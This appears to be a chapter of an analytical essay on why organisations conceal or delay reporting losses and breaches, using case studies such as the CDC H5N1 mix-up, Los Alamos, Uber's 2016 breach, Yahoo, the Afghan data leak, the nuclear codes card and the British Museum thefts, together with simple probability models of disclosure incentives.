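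Chickens at the poultry laboratory died when they should have survived. On 23 May its researchers told the CDC team leader that they had found H5N1, and the CDC team confirmed this the same day. US rules class the virus as a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin that only registered laboratories may hold and that they need approval to transfer. The transfer therefore broke the rules, though nobody had intended it. The news then moved slowly:

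| Stage | Days | What delayed the news |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader learns of the H5N1 (23 May) and tells the branch chief (23 June) | 31 | The team leader thought no report was necessary |
| Branch chief learns (23 June) and the division director learns from the team leader (2 July) | 9 | The branch chief concentrated on finding out who had the virus and how they had handled it |
| Division director learns (2 July), and senior leadership and the select agent programme learn (9 July) | 7 | The director wanted more information, then waited for a meeting with everyone involved |
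| **Total** | **47** | |

The team leader said their first thought was that the mistake had wasted a colleague's resources at the poultry laboratory. When they later considered the select agent rules, they concluded that they did not have to report the mistake because the virus had never escaped. Both laboratories had handled the virus with the precautions that H5N1 requires.

The rules gave some support to this view. They required laboratories to report the theft, loss or release of a select agent immediately, but the official guidance did not say that an unauthorised transfer counted as a release. The team leader had completed the CDC's training on reporting, but none of its practice scenarios resembled this incident. On 7 May, about two weeks before the discovery, the division had finished a new chart showing when to notify managers, but it covered only possible exposures, injuries and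 illness. The poultry laboratory also gave no indication that it planned to report the matter, which may have reassured the team leader.

CDC's reviewers accepted that the team leader's delay did not appear deliberate, but they rejected unclear rules as an excuse. They thought sound professional judgement called for telling a supervisor immediately, whatever the rules said about select agents, because other people had received a contaminated sample.

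One of those recipients was a second CDC team, which was still using contaminated material a month after the discovery. On 23 June, its leader emailed the first team about strange test results and worried that the second team had made an error. The first team's leader phoned the branch chief the same day.

The timing fits the holder's inequality, since the email made discovery much more likely. It fits an innocent explanation just as well, because the email also showed that the contamination was now causing trouble for colleagues. The published evidence can't show which explanation is right. Much of the evidence about intent comes from staff describing their own thoughts in interviews, and the CDC was investigating itself. The reviewers also had emails between the two laboratories. These gave no sign that anyone had discussed the select agent rules, which counts somewhat in the team leader's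 favour.

Investigators could make a stricter check on the account of the scientist who had prepared the samples. The scientist described a careful procedure that would have taken at least 90 minutes. Electronic entry records and a sign-out sheet showed that only 51 minutes had passed between opening the freezer and leaving the suite, including a shower and a change of clothes. The scientist acknowledged rushing to get to a noon meeting but could not remember the details almost six months later, and there were no written notes of the procedure. Even an honest holder may be unable to give an accurate account if nobody asks until long afterwards.

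The two more senior managers also have a reasonable case. The branch chief immediately found out which teams had the virus, and by the end of that day staff had destroyed every contaminated stock or locked it in an approved freezer. The director reported the incident a week after hearing of it, and notified the poultry laboratory first. But the managers had no need to finish finding samples or facts before phoning their superiors. They could have said that H5N1 had gone to the wrong places and that they were still working out the rest.

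The CDC knows of no people or animals that were exposed to H5N1 through the mistake, other than the laboratory animals in the experiments. The delay could still have caused harm, because the first team had planned to send the contaminated virus to a children's research hospital as well. The team never sent it, but had no record of destroying the material.

The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, learned of the incident weeks after it happened. "I can think of no valid explanation," he said of the delay, according to PBS's *Following anthrax, bird flu incidents, CDC reviews lab safety protocol*. There were explanations, though he could reasonably find them inadequate. The available evidence shows poor judgement and delay, but does not justify calling the delay concealment.

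### The investigators at Los Alamos

Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory saw what could happen to people who pressed their managers about losses. In January 2002, Glenn Walp took charge of the laboratory's security inquiries, working with another investigator, Steven Doran. Physics Today's *Browne Leaves Los Alamos Directorship Perplexed but Resigned* reports that both were former police chiefs and that they claimed the laboratory had lost about $3 million of equipment, including more than 260 computers.

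The laboratory dismissed both investigators on 25 November 2002, a week after an official inquiry began into whether managers were covering up thefts. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Operations at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003) called the dismissals "incomprehensible". Walp had told his managers in advance that the inspectors would hold interviews. The inspectors interviewed one of the investigators on 20 November, and a laboratory memo setting out the reasons for the dismissals is dated the same day.

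Stanley Busboom, the laboratory's former security chief, defended the dismissals to Congress. He had given both men high ratings in October, but said that the ratings covered only their work up to July, and that its quality had since fallen drastically. Government Executive's *Former Los Alamos officials deny accusations of mismanagement* (2003) reports his testimony and the inspectors' findings, which largely supported the investigators' complaints. The inspectors had examined the laboratory's written reasons for the dismissals and concluded that a substantial number did not withstand scrutiny, though the men's work may have declined in the autumn.

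Joseph Salgado, the laboratory's former deputy director, also denied impeding the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Los Alamos Lab Boss Denies Impeding Probe*. The University of California, which ran the laboratory for the government, had fired him in January 2003. That same month it rehired Walp and Doran as advisers to its president, according to Government Executive's *Fired Los Alamos investigators rehired* (2003).

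It is fair to say that the laboratory discouraged reports and dismissed two people who had made them, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General did not substantiate the allegation that managers had deliberately hidden crimes. After interviewing more than 60 people, the inspectors concluded that managers' actions had obscured serious problems, "whether intended as a cover-up or not".

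One of those actions shows how easily a manager can stop bad news for a respectable reason. In April 2002, the laboratory's finance office sent all managers a memo about "disturbing negative trends". Property missing from the 2001 inventory had nearly tripled in a year, to $723,000, and staff had reported another $533,000 of property lost or stolen. In the memo, the office listed the losses of each part of the laboratory and asked every division for a plan to reduce them.

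The laboratory withdrew the memo the next day. Managers explained that each division needed only its own figures and that publishing the whole list was insensitive to people's privacy. That was a sensible objection to the list, but the request for plans lapsed too, and some of the new loss reports the memo had promised were never fully produced.

The finance office had also warned that the losses would hurt the laboratory's official rating for managing property. Such a rating raises r for managers because it makes an honest count look like poor performance. In December 2002, while missing property was being investigated, the government agency responsible for the laboratory still rated its property management "excellent". The inspectors said the rating process needed review.

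Other documents encouraged staff to protect the laboratory. Before a government review of computer security, a briefing titled "Surviving the [I&E] Audit" told them to "resist the temptation to 'spill your guts'" and warned that handwritten notes "are not easily disavowed". A senior manager who saw the briefing during the inquiry called it "stupid", and the laboratory issued a clarification. The laboratory also required its internal auditors, whose job is to find faults, to sign a promise not to use information in ways that could appear detrimental to the laboratory.

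Fear was probably not the only reason for poor reporting at Los Alamos. Employees signed for the equipment in their charge, but managers generally did not hold them accountable for missing items and wrote these off at the end of an inventory cycle. An official who handled payments could not recall any employee paying for a lost item. For many holders, both r and c may therefore have been close to zero. Someone in that position has no reason to hide a loss or to put much effort into dealing with it.

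The reports that did arrive often had too little detail to be useful. Walp complained that investigators of computer thefts had not asked what data the machines held. The report on a security radio that disappeared in 2001 did not give the frequencies that the loss might have exposed. In December 2002, the laboratory's information office counted at least 363 computers missing over four years, of which 258 were lost, 44 were stolen and 61 could not be located. It concluded that none had held classified information. This may be true, but the inspectors did not verify it, and one of the office's officials said the numbers did not match earlier reports.

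The inspectors thought the dismissals must have discouraged other employees from speaking out. Anyone at the laboratory who followed the news had reason to raise their estimate of r in the holder's inequality. The rehiring may have lowered that estimate again, but Doran said that he and Walp would not be working on laboratory property or conducting investigations.

Walp believed that the motive for keeping thefts quiet came from people senior to ordinary managers. He told reporters there was a calculated effort to protect the university's contract to run the laboratory, which he called "the golden calf", according to Fox News' *Energy Dept Stunned at Los Alamos Problems*. The inspectors did not establish that motive, but the contract was at risk because the Energy Department was deciding whether to end the 60-year arrangement.

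## Why executives and lawyers keep incidents inside

The University of California risked losing a 60-year contract if the government thought badly enough of how Los Alamos looked after its property. Executives often face similar pressure. Like an engineer, an executive who reports a missing drive puts her own career at risk, but she may also endanger the organisation's income and the jobs of people who did nothing wrong.

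Executives answer for the whole organisation, so outsiders will treat an incident in one department as evidence about all of them. Executives also control who knows about an incident. They can restrict the news to a small group for sound security reasons, but the people in that group may then assume that someone else has told the regulator. A sale, share listing or official investigation is often under way, which makes disclosure much more damaging than usual. Executives also have lawyers, who can tell them what they must disclose but can also look for an argument that they need not disclose an incident.

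### How an executive's interest differs from the organisation's

Suppose that disclosing a breach would cost a company $100 million in lost business, while silence would cost it $150 million on average, allowing for the chance of exposure. The company should disclose and save $50 million. Its chief executive owns 0.5% of the shares, so her part of that saving is $250,000. If disclosure would also cost her a $2 million bonus, she is better off keeping quiet.

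Tenure has a similar effect. By the holder's inequality, silence looks better when r, the loss from reporting now, is greater than q × c, the chance of discovery times the loss from being found out. Suppose r is 10 and c is 25, so silence looks better if q is below 40%, and a hidden breach has a 20% chance of coming out each year. An executive who expects to leave in two years puts q at 1 − 0.8² = 36% and stays silent. Over ten years the organisation faces a q of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so it would have done better to report.

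The executive's expected loss from staying silent is 0.36 × 25 = 9, which is less than the 10 from reporting. The organisation's expected loss from the executive's silence is 0.89 × 25 ≈ 22.

The example assumes that executives escape blame once they leave, which is not always true. Personal liability can make c much higher for an executive than for the company, since only the executive can go to prison. That should make executives more willing to disclose. But it can also discourage disclosure by an executive who has already assured a regulator that nothing is wrong, because reporting the incident would contradict that assurance.

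The company's interest also differs from the public's. If a buyer would pay less for a company that has lost its customers' data, its owners and executives both gain by keeping quiet about the loss, which harms the buyer and the customers.

### The Uber breach of 2016

Joseph Sullivan, chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber, learned of a new breach ten days after testifying under oath about the company's data security. The court rulings in his case, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, describe in unusual detail what he did next.

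In 2014, a hacker found a login key in code that was publicly visible on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. The hacker used the key to get into Uber's data store at Amazon Web Services and download information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, then began investigating Uber's data security. Uber hired Sullivan in April 2015. The next month the FTC demanded information about any other unauthorised access to personal data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (2022).

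In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same type of key and used it on the same data store. They took records on about 57 million users, and some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The data they downloaded was unencrypted. On 14 November they emailed Sullivan and demanded money.

Sullivan's team quickly confirmed the theft and kept a running log of its response. Someone commented in the log that Sullivan had just testified on this topic. In another comment, Sullivan wrote that the breach might "play very badly based on previous assertions". He told a subordinate that the news couldn't get out, and the story for people outside the security group was that "this investigation does not exist".

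Uber already ran a bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark developed a theory that Uber could treat the hackers as its own agents and so avoid any duty to disclose. Sullivan then told him that they would treat the breach as a bug bounty.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin in December 2016, ten times its usual maximum bounty. In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements promising to destroy the data and never to discuss the matter without Uber's permission. The agreements also falsely stated that the hackers had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that this wording was Sullivan's idea, and that when Clark pointed out the error, Sullivan said it would stay. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms, but Uber identified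 them in January 2017 and had them sign again in their real names.

| Person or body | What they learned |
|---|---|
| Travis Kalanick, chief executive until 2017 | Heard of the breach early on; Sullivan later told him that the hackers had signed |
| Craig Clark, lawyer on Sullivan's team | Knew of the breach and helped draft the agreements |
| Uber's general counsel | Not told by Sullivan, who told other employees the opposite |
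| FTC | Nothing until November 2017 |
| Riders and drivers | Nothing until November 2017 |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive from autumn 2017 | A false account from Sullivan, then the truth from an investigation |

The two sides also disagree about an in-house lawyer who managed the FTC case. Sullivan's lawyers say this lawyer knew of the breach. Prosecutors say Sullivan withheld it from every lawyer handling or overseeing the case (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, 2023).

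Meanwhile Sullivan approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted the private data it stored at Amazon, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted. The FTC accepted a settlement without knowing about the second breach.

The breach stayed secret for about a year. When Khosrowshahi took over, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded no data, and left out the size of the breach and of the payment. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC withdrew from the settlement and negotiated a stricter one.

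Concealing the breach also did harm outside Uber. Prosecutors say Sullivan knew the hackers were extorting other companies, and that after the cover-up they broke into another one, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too.

### How a new label hides an incident

One advantage of relabelling an incident over staying silent is that it leaves a record that looks complete. An auditor who went through Uber's payments would have found a bounty, a signed contract and a closed case. Reporting rules usually apply to categories of event, so whoever chooses the category also decides whether the rule applies, and the staff who process the paperwork afterwards don't have to lie.

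A new label can also be an honest correction, since investigators often find that an apparent theft was a test or that a researcher who got into a system meant no harm. Three features of the Uber payment count against that explanation. Sullivan asked for the label after he knew what had happened. The agreement had to include a false statement for the label to fit. The payment was also nearly 50 times the average from the programme's first 100 days, when Uber paid a little over $345,000 for more than 160 flaws, or roughly $2,000 each.

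### Sullivan's defence and the verdict

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020 with obstructing the FTC's proceedings and with misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious federal crime and taking steps to conceal it. A jury convicted him of both in October 2022. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) describes the case as probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a breach.

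Sullivan's lawyers argue in Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, that he was doing his job. They say the chief executive approved the payment, 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, and the team documented it carefully. They also say that in-house lawyers, not Sullivan, were responsible for deciding what to disclose, that nobody at Uber suggested telling the FTC, and that the hackers never spread the data further.

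Much of this is a fair complaint about who stood trial. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* (2023) reports that the judge, William Orrick, said at sentencing that Kalanick was "at least as culpable" and asked why prosecutors had not charged him. But other people's knowledge doesn't show that Sullivan was honest. The FTC was the body entitled to the information, and none of the 31 employees told it either. Their silence is better evidence that a whole group can easily leave reporting to someone else.

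The claim that the payment protected users is stronger. Sullivan's lawyers point out that Orrick called the payment and the agreements part of solving the problem. The government replied in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) that Orrick was only observing how successfully Sullivan had bottled up the breach. Both sides can be partly right, because Uber could have protected users by paying the hackers to delete the data, and still told the FTC about the breach the same day and made no false statement about what the hackers had taken.

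Clark's legal advice did not protect Sullivan either. Clark testified that he had told the team it could treat the incident as an authorised bounty if it secured the data, made sure the data had gone no further and obtained the agreements. Orrick ruled that the jury could still find that Sullivan knew the incident could not be treated that way. Sullivan was a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, and a year later he described the intruder to Khosrowshahi as "unauthorized". He had also asked his lawyer how to reach a conclusion, rather than whether it was correct.

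Having other motives was not a defence either, because Orrick had instructed the jurors that obstruction had to be a substantial purpose but not necessarily the main one. Orrick had also told them that the attempt did not have to succeed.

Prosecutors asked for Sullivan to serve 15 months in prison. In May 2023 Judge Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Orrick had received 186 letters, including one signed by more than 50 security chiefs, and some of the writers feared going to prison for making similar choices. Orrick doubted that they understood the facts, and warned that the next such defendant would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis". Sullivan told the court that he should have fought for transparency and insisted that Clark bring in a second lawyer.

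### What the appeals settled

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld both convictions in March 2025. Sullivan had challenged the misprision conviction by arguing that the agreements authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no longer a crime to conceal. The judges answered that access is either authorised or not when it happens. They added that if companies could change this later, extortionists could demand immunity as part of the ransom, and a company could make an honest researcher a criminal by withdrawing permission the next day.

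Sullivan's argument about obstruction matters more to other executives. He argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the trial judge should have told the jury that silence without such a duty is not a crime. In its original opinion, the appeals court held that the judge was right to leave this instruction out (McKeown, 2025, *USA v. Sullivan*). Uber had a duty to answer the FTC, and someone who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty even if he has no such duty himself.

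The court replaced that opinion on 12 November 2025. The judges no longer said that leaving out the instruction was correct, only that any error was harmless, because on these facts the jury could not have found that Sullivan withheld information to obstruct the FTC without also finding that he caused Uber to break its duty. They left open whether an executive who only keeps quiet, with no duty to speak, commits obstruction. Sullivan's conviction stood, but the new ruling is less useful against executives who do less than he did.

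In March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to decide a different question, whether judges must tell jurors explicitly that a defendant's conduct needs a "nexus", or close connection, to the official proceeding. By then the government agreed that the law requires a nexus, but it argued that the jury instructions had conveyed this and that the evidence was overwhelming. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June records that the justices refused to hear the case. They gave no reasons, and a refusal doesn't mean they endorsed the lower court's reasoning.

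### Yahoo's silence from 2014 to 2016

Yahoo's users and investors waited longer than Uber's to learn of a breach, though nobody at Yahoo is known to have invented a label for it or paid anyone to keep quiet. Within days of an intrusion in December 2014, Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen what the team called the "crown jewels", including usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, according to the SEC (2018), the US securities regulator. The breach affected more than 500 million accounts. Senior managers and the legal department were informed, but Yahoo did not disclose the breach until September 2016.

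The SEC found that Yahoo had not properly investigated its 2014 data breach or adequately considered whether investors needed to know. Yahoo's filings described breaches as something that might happen in future. In 2018 the company paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The charge was negligence-based fraud, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone had meant to deceive (Willkie, *SEC Fines Yahoo $35 Million for Failure to Disclose 2014 Data Breach*, 2018).

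Yahoo's board also investigated, and the company said in its March 2017 annual report that its legal team had known enough in 2014 to justify substantial further inquiry but had not pursued it sufficiently. The board's investigators did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed the information, so the published findings show a serious failure to inquire and disclose but do not prove concealment. The general counsel resigned, and the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, lost her 2016 bonus.

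Yahoo's breach became public while the company was selling its main business to Verizon. Verizon had agreed in July 2016 to pay about $4.83 billion, and in February 2017 the two companies cut the price by $350 million, to $4.48 billion. The cut was about 7% of the original price and ten times the later SEC penalty. Yahoo also paid $80 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement Action*.

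The price cut shows why executives dread disclosing a theft during a sale, and why a buyer has a strong claim to know about it before signing. But the cut can't be attributed to Yahoo's silence alone. By then Yahoo had also disclosed a separate, larger theft from 2013, and Verizon might have paid less even if Yahoo had reported both thefts promptly.

### When secrecy is legitimate

Organisations sometimes have good reasons not to announce an incident, and AI labs can cite most of them too. Each reason justifies withholding information only from certain people and for a limited time.

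- **An unpatched hole.** Announcing a flaw before fixing it tells other attackers where to look. This is a reason to wait until the repair is finished, and to leave technical details out of the first notice.
- **A police request.** Investigators may want suspects to believe that nobody has noticed them. The organisation must have told the police first, and securities rules allow listed companies only a narrow delay of this kind. Uber told no authority, so it could not use this reason.
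- **Legal privilege.** Clients can keep their communications with lawyers confidential, which lets them ask frank questions about their own mistakes. Privilege covers the advice and not the underlying facts. Yahoo could have kept its lawyers' opinions private, but the theft of 500 million users' data did not become privileged because a lawyer knew of it. A company that fears lawsuits may still be tempted to route everything through its lawyers and write down as little as possible.
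- **Danger to people named.** Publicity may lead an enemy to a list of informants or patients. But those people may also need a warning in order to protect themselves.

None of these reasons normally justifies keeping an incident from a regulator that can receive it in confidence. An executive who cites one of them should therefore be able to say who knows about the incident and when the reason will stop applying.

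### The Afghan data leak

A leak from the UK Ministry of Defence put the people it named in grave danger. In February 2022 an official emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's secure systems, believing it held details of about 150 people. It actually held data on nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces and feared reprisals from the Taliban. The ministry discovered the leak only in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook.

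Journalists soon heard about it, and the ministry went to the High Court. On 1 September 2023 a judge granted a superinjunction, an order that forbids people to report the information or the order's existence. It lasted 683 days, during which the government secretly began moving to Britain some of the people at greatest risk.

The argument for the order was that if the Taliban did not know about the list, a news report would prompt them to look for it, and the people on it could die. Secrecy allowed time to get some of them out. Martin Chamberlain, a High Court judge, decided that the order should end, but the Court of Appeal accepted the argument in July 2024 and kept the order in force.

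Chamberlain thought it quite possible that the Taliban already knew about the list. If so, secrecy protected nobody and deprived the people named of a warning that might have led them to hide or flee. He also objected that ministers were making decisions about thousands of lives and billions of pounds without public debate. Voters in Britain's July 2024 general election knew nothing about the leak or the secret relocation scheme.

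Much of the disagreement comes down to one probability. Let p be the chance that the Taliban already have the list, B the harm that secrecy prevents if they don't, and W the harm that a missing warning causes if they do. Secrecy is the better choice while

(1 − p) × B > p × W

Secrecy is worthwhile until p passes 75% if B is three times W, or 50% if the two are equal. Nobody could measure p, and it probably rose as more people learned of the leak, so an order that was right in September 2023 could have become wrong a year later under the same principle.

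A review for the government by Paul Rimmer, a retired official, concluded in 2025 that the Taliban probably had other ways to identify such people, and that appearing on the list was unlikely to be enough to make someone a target. Chamberlain lifted the order on 15 July 2025. Rimmer's findings weaken the case for keeping the secret so long, but the judges did not have them in 2023. The findings suggest that the danger was smaller than feared, but they don't show that the fear was a pretext.

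The order also protected the ministry from embarrassment over its own mistake, so the claim of danger needed independent checks. The ministry told the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, and judges reviewed the order repeatedly. Because of these checks, keeping the leak from the press and public was lawful secrecy rather than concealment. Not telling Parliament is harder to defend, because the government could have briefed the Intelligence and Security Committee in confidence without alerting the Taliban. The committee, whose members can receive secret material, said it had not heard of the leak until the order ended.

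## How a missing asset passes its checks

If the holder, the manager and the executives all keep quiet about a loss, it comes to light only when someone else looks for the asset. This is one reason organisations count their stock, inspect their safes and keep access logs. Good checks can also discourage silence in advance, because they raise q, the chance of discovery in the holder's inequality.

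Many checks are good at finding honest mistakes but poor at finding concealed ones. If an inspector asks to see a drive, a holder who hasn't noticed it is missing will go to fetch it and find it gone. A holder who is hiding the loss will have an answer ready, such as a signed form or a story about a colleague who has borrowed the drive. If the inspector accepts this, the records will show the drive as present.

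To catch a concealed loss, the inspector has to look at the asset itself, because a signature proves only that someone signed. The inspector should also have no stake in the result, which rules out the holder and usually the holder's manager, since managers may soften bad news about their own units. An asset that the inspector can't see today has to count as missing until someone sees it. Most such assets are safe, but the inspector can't tell which, because a holder who has lost an asset can give the same excuse as one who hasn't.

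### The president's nuclear card

To order a nuclear strike, a US president must prove his identity with codes printed on a card called "the biscuit". Around 2000, the card was missing for months, according to General Hugh Shelton's *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?*, which draws on his memoir. Shelton was then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the US armed forces.

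The Department of Defense sent an official to the White House every 30 days to look at the card, and every four months the official replaced it. On one visit, an aide told the official that President Clinton had the card. The aide went to get it but came back without it, saying that the president was in an urgent meeting but took the codes very seriously and kept them close. The official was unhappy but didn't want to interrupt, so he left the check until the next month. A different official made the next visit and heard much the same story. This went on until the card was due for replacement, when the aide had to hand over the old one and had no idea where it was.

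The department then issued new codes within minutes, so a prompt report would have quickly ended the problem. A stranger who found the card probably could not have done much with it. The Week's *Did Bill Clinton lose America's nuclear launch codes?* cites Fran Townsend, a former homeland security adviser, who said the card was only one part of the launch procedure. Shelton worried that the president could not have ordered a strike without it. The armed forces had backup command posts on the ground and in the air, but the monthly check on the card relied on one aide's word.

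The aide may not have been lying. Shelton thinks Clinton assumed the aide had the card, and the aide may have assumed, at least at first, that Clinton had it. In that case, the aide was careless rather than dishonest. Either way, the officials would have found the loss if they had insisted on seeing the card.

Accepting the aide's word meant that the card was actually checked only every four months, when it was replaced, instead of every month. A strict monthly inspection reveals a loss within 30 days, and after about 15 days on average if losses happen at random times. If the card has to be shown only when it is replaced, a loss can go unnoticed for up to four months, or two on average.

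The excuses were also evidence in themselves, if anyone had added them up. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that the card is missing, and that a president who does have it is genuinely unavailable on one visit in five. An aide without the card has an excuse every time. After n excuses in a row, the chance that the card is missing is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ)

The chance that the asset is missing is about 5% after one excuse, 20% after two and 56% after three. An official who made all three visits would have good reason to raise the alarm. But if a different official makes each visit and nobody passes on a note, each hears a single reasonable excuse and puts the chance at 5%. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen wherever inspectors rotate and the form has no box for "not seen".

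The replacement exposed the loss because the aide couldn't complete it without the old card. It also didn't depend on the official's willingness to disturb the president, which someone from the Pentagon will naturally hesitate to do when he is only vaguely uneasy. Shelton says the department changed the procedure afterwards, so that the inspector now has to wait until he sees the card, with no exceptions. The inspector no longer has to decide whether to insist, and he can blame the rule for any awkwardness.

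The story rests on memoirs, and Shelton's differs from that of Robert Patterson, a military aide to Clinton from 1996 to 1998. Patterson wrote in a 2003 book that Clinton lost the card in 1998, just as the Monica Lewinsky scandal broke. According to The Independent's *Did Bill Clinton really ‘lose’ the nuclear codes as Trump claimed*, neither Clinton nor the executive branch has officially confirmed either version. Patterson is a long-standing critic of Clinton, while Shelton was describing visits that other people had made. Shelton allows that the two accounts may concern the same incident, but Patterson's covers a short period, with no months of excuses. If Patterson is right, we can learn little from the case about monthly inspections.

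The two men do agree on how the loss was discovered. Patterson recalled asking Clinton for the card so that he could replace the codes.

### The British Museum's assurance

Seeing the asset is not always enough, as the British Museum found when a dealer warned it about thefts. In August 2023 the museum announced that objects from its collection were missing, stolen or damaged. About 2,000 were affected, mostly ancient gems and jewellery. One or more thieves had taken some 1,500 and damaged the other 500, often by removing their gold.

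The museum had dismissed a senior curator, Peter Higgs, the month before, and it is suing him. He denies any wrongdoing. By April 2026 police had not arrested or charged anyone, according to Bailey's *Ittai Gradel, gems expert who uncovered British Museum thefts, dies aged 61* (2026). The claims about what Higgs did are the museum's allegations in its lawsuit, but the museum's failure to act on the warning is well documented.

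Ittai Gradel, a Danish antiquities dealer, wrote to the museum in February 2021 that he had seen its gems for sale on eBay and that the seller appeared to be Higgs. He included a PayPal receipt with the seller's name. In July the deputy director, Jonathan Williams, replied that a "thorough investigation" had found all objects accounted for. Gradel persisted, and in October 2022 the director, Hartwig Fischer, assured a trustee that there was no evidence of wrongdoing. Fischer also wrote that the three items Gradel had mentioned were "in the collection". BBC News' *British Museum bosses first alerted to thefts in 2021* quotes the emails.

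At least one gem that Gradel had traced to the eBay seller was in the museum only because a buyer had returned it. Malcolm Hay, a British dealer who had bought the gem in good faith, gave it back in May 2021, two months before Williams wrote his reply. Hay said the museum showed little interest in where he had got it. Anyone who checked the storeroom in July would have found the gem in its place and could have ticked it off.

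The museum now believes that Higgs had prepared an explanation for this gem. According to BBC News' *British Museum gems for sale on eBay*, the museum's court papers allege that the day after Gradel's email, he reported that the gem had been lost decades earlier, and that he inserted a catalogue note faked to look as if it was written in 1963. The museum also believes that in 2016 he took another gem from a storeroom, advertised it on eBay for £40, withdrew the listing within hours and returned the gem the next day without its gold mount.

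If these claims are true, both the shelf and the catalogue could have misled an inspector who checked nothing else. The better evidence was outside the museum. Gradel had years of receipts, and Hay could have named the person who sold him the gem. But BBC News' *British Museum deputy director to leave after thefts inquiry* reports that Williams never contacted Gradel for more information. After the thefts became public, Fischer complained that Gradel had held more objects than he had told the museum about. Gradel called this an outright lie and said he had made himself available.

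None of this shows that the museum's leaders knew of the thefts and hid them, and honest misjudgement is more likely. In 2021 they told the government department that sponsors the museum about the allegations and their own mistaken conclusion, which they would be unlikely to do in a cover-up. Fischer resigned in August 2023, admitting that the museum had not responded to the warnings as fully as it should have. The leaders did have a stake in the answer, because several countries want objects back from the British Museum and it defends keeping them partly by claiming that it keeps them safe.

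### An audit under the suspect's supervision

The museum's own staff began to find the losses separately in December 2021, when a spot check by internal auditors found that an object was missing from its place in the Greece and Rome department. The Independent's *British Museum must document entire collection after thefts* reports that this led to a wider audit, which began in April 2022. A curator was to check every item, supervised by the head of the department, Higgs, whom Gradel had accused by name a year earlier.

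She found that more than 300 registered objects were damaged or stolen. In one storeroom, 1,161 unregistered objects were also missing, more than three-quarters of its contents. She gave Higgs her preliminary reports in late December 2022. The museum claims he then tried several times to delay passing them on, first because it was nearly the weekend, then because of Christmas, and finally because it was his birthday.

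The curator insisted, and the findings soon reached Fischer and the chair of the trustees, George Osborne, who called in the police. This was 22 months after Gradel's warning. The audit worked only because a junior member of staff stood up to her boss. A more timid curator might have waited until after Christmas, or longer. The museum could have avoided this risk by having the curator report to the internal auditors.

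The public did not find out for about another seven months, because the police had asked the museum to keep quiet while they investigated. This secrecy was lawful and different in kind from the earlier failures.

### Objects on no list

An auditor can check that every object in the catalogue is on the shelves, or that every object on the shelves is in the catalogue. Neither check will reveal that an uncatalogued object is missing. A thief who knows the collection well can therefore steal uncatalogued objects with little fear of a stock check.

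The gems had gone unregistered for about two centuries. In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the interim director, Mark Jones, told MPs that they arrived as part of a large collection in the early 19th century. Scholars at the time thought poorly of them because many turned out to be recent rather than ancient, and nobody later corrected the decision not to register them. Jones said that by the end the stolen objects "were really known only to one person".

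With a list, finding the theft would have been easy. If three-quarters of a storeroom's contents are gone, the chance that five objects picked at random are all still there is about

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. An auditor could have done this in a morning. Without a list there was nothing to pick from, and an auditor who checked only registered objects could have checked thousands without learning that the others had gone.

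The missing list also made Gradel's warning harder to check. According to Clive Efford, an MP on the committee, only three of the more than 70 objects Gradel had bought were digitally catalogued. The museum could compare those three with its records, but it had much less information about the rest.

The museum has about 8 million objects. Jones told the committee that about 1 million were unregistered, another 300,000 had only paper records and 1.1 million had digital records without a photograph. Osborne promised to complete these records in five years for about £10 million, or roughly £4 for each of the 2.4 million objects. One estimate put to the committee allowed an hour per object. Since £4 would not cover an hour's pay, the work must either go much faster than that or cost more. The museum plans to save time by recording some large groups, such as a million cigarette cards, as single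 collections.

Old paperwork can partly replace a proper list. Infobae's *La “misión imposible” del Museo Británico* (2026) describes staff comparing historical records with what is on the shelves. If the museum had three glass tubes in 1860, they can check that it still has three. The museum had recovered 654 of the stolen objects by 2026.

Outsiders can also help detect missing assets if they know what the organisation is supposed to have. Osborne described people like Gradel as part of the museum's alarm system. Osborne and Jones both argued that publishing the collection would make it safer. Their argument is a good one for museums, but an army or an intelligence agency can't publish a catalogue of its secrets, so it needs more inspectors of its own.

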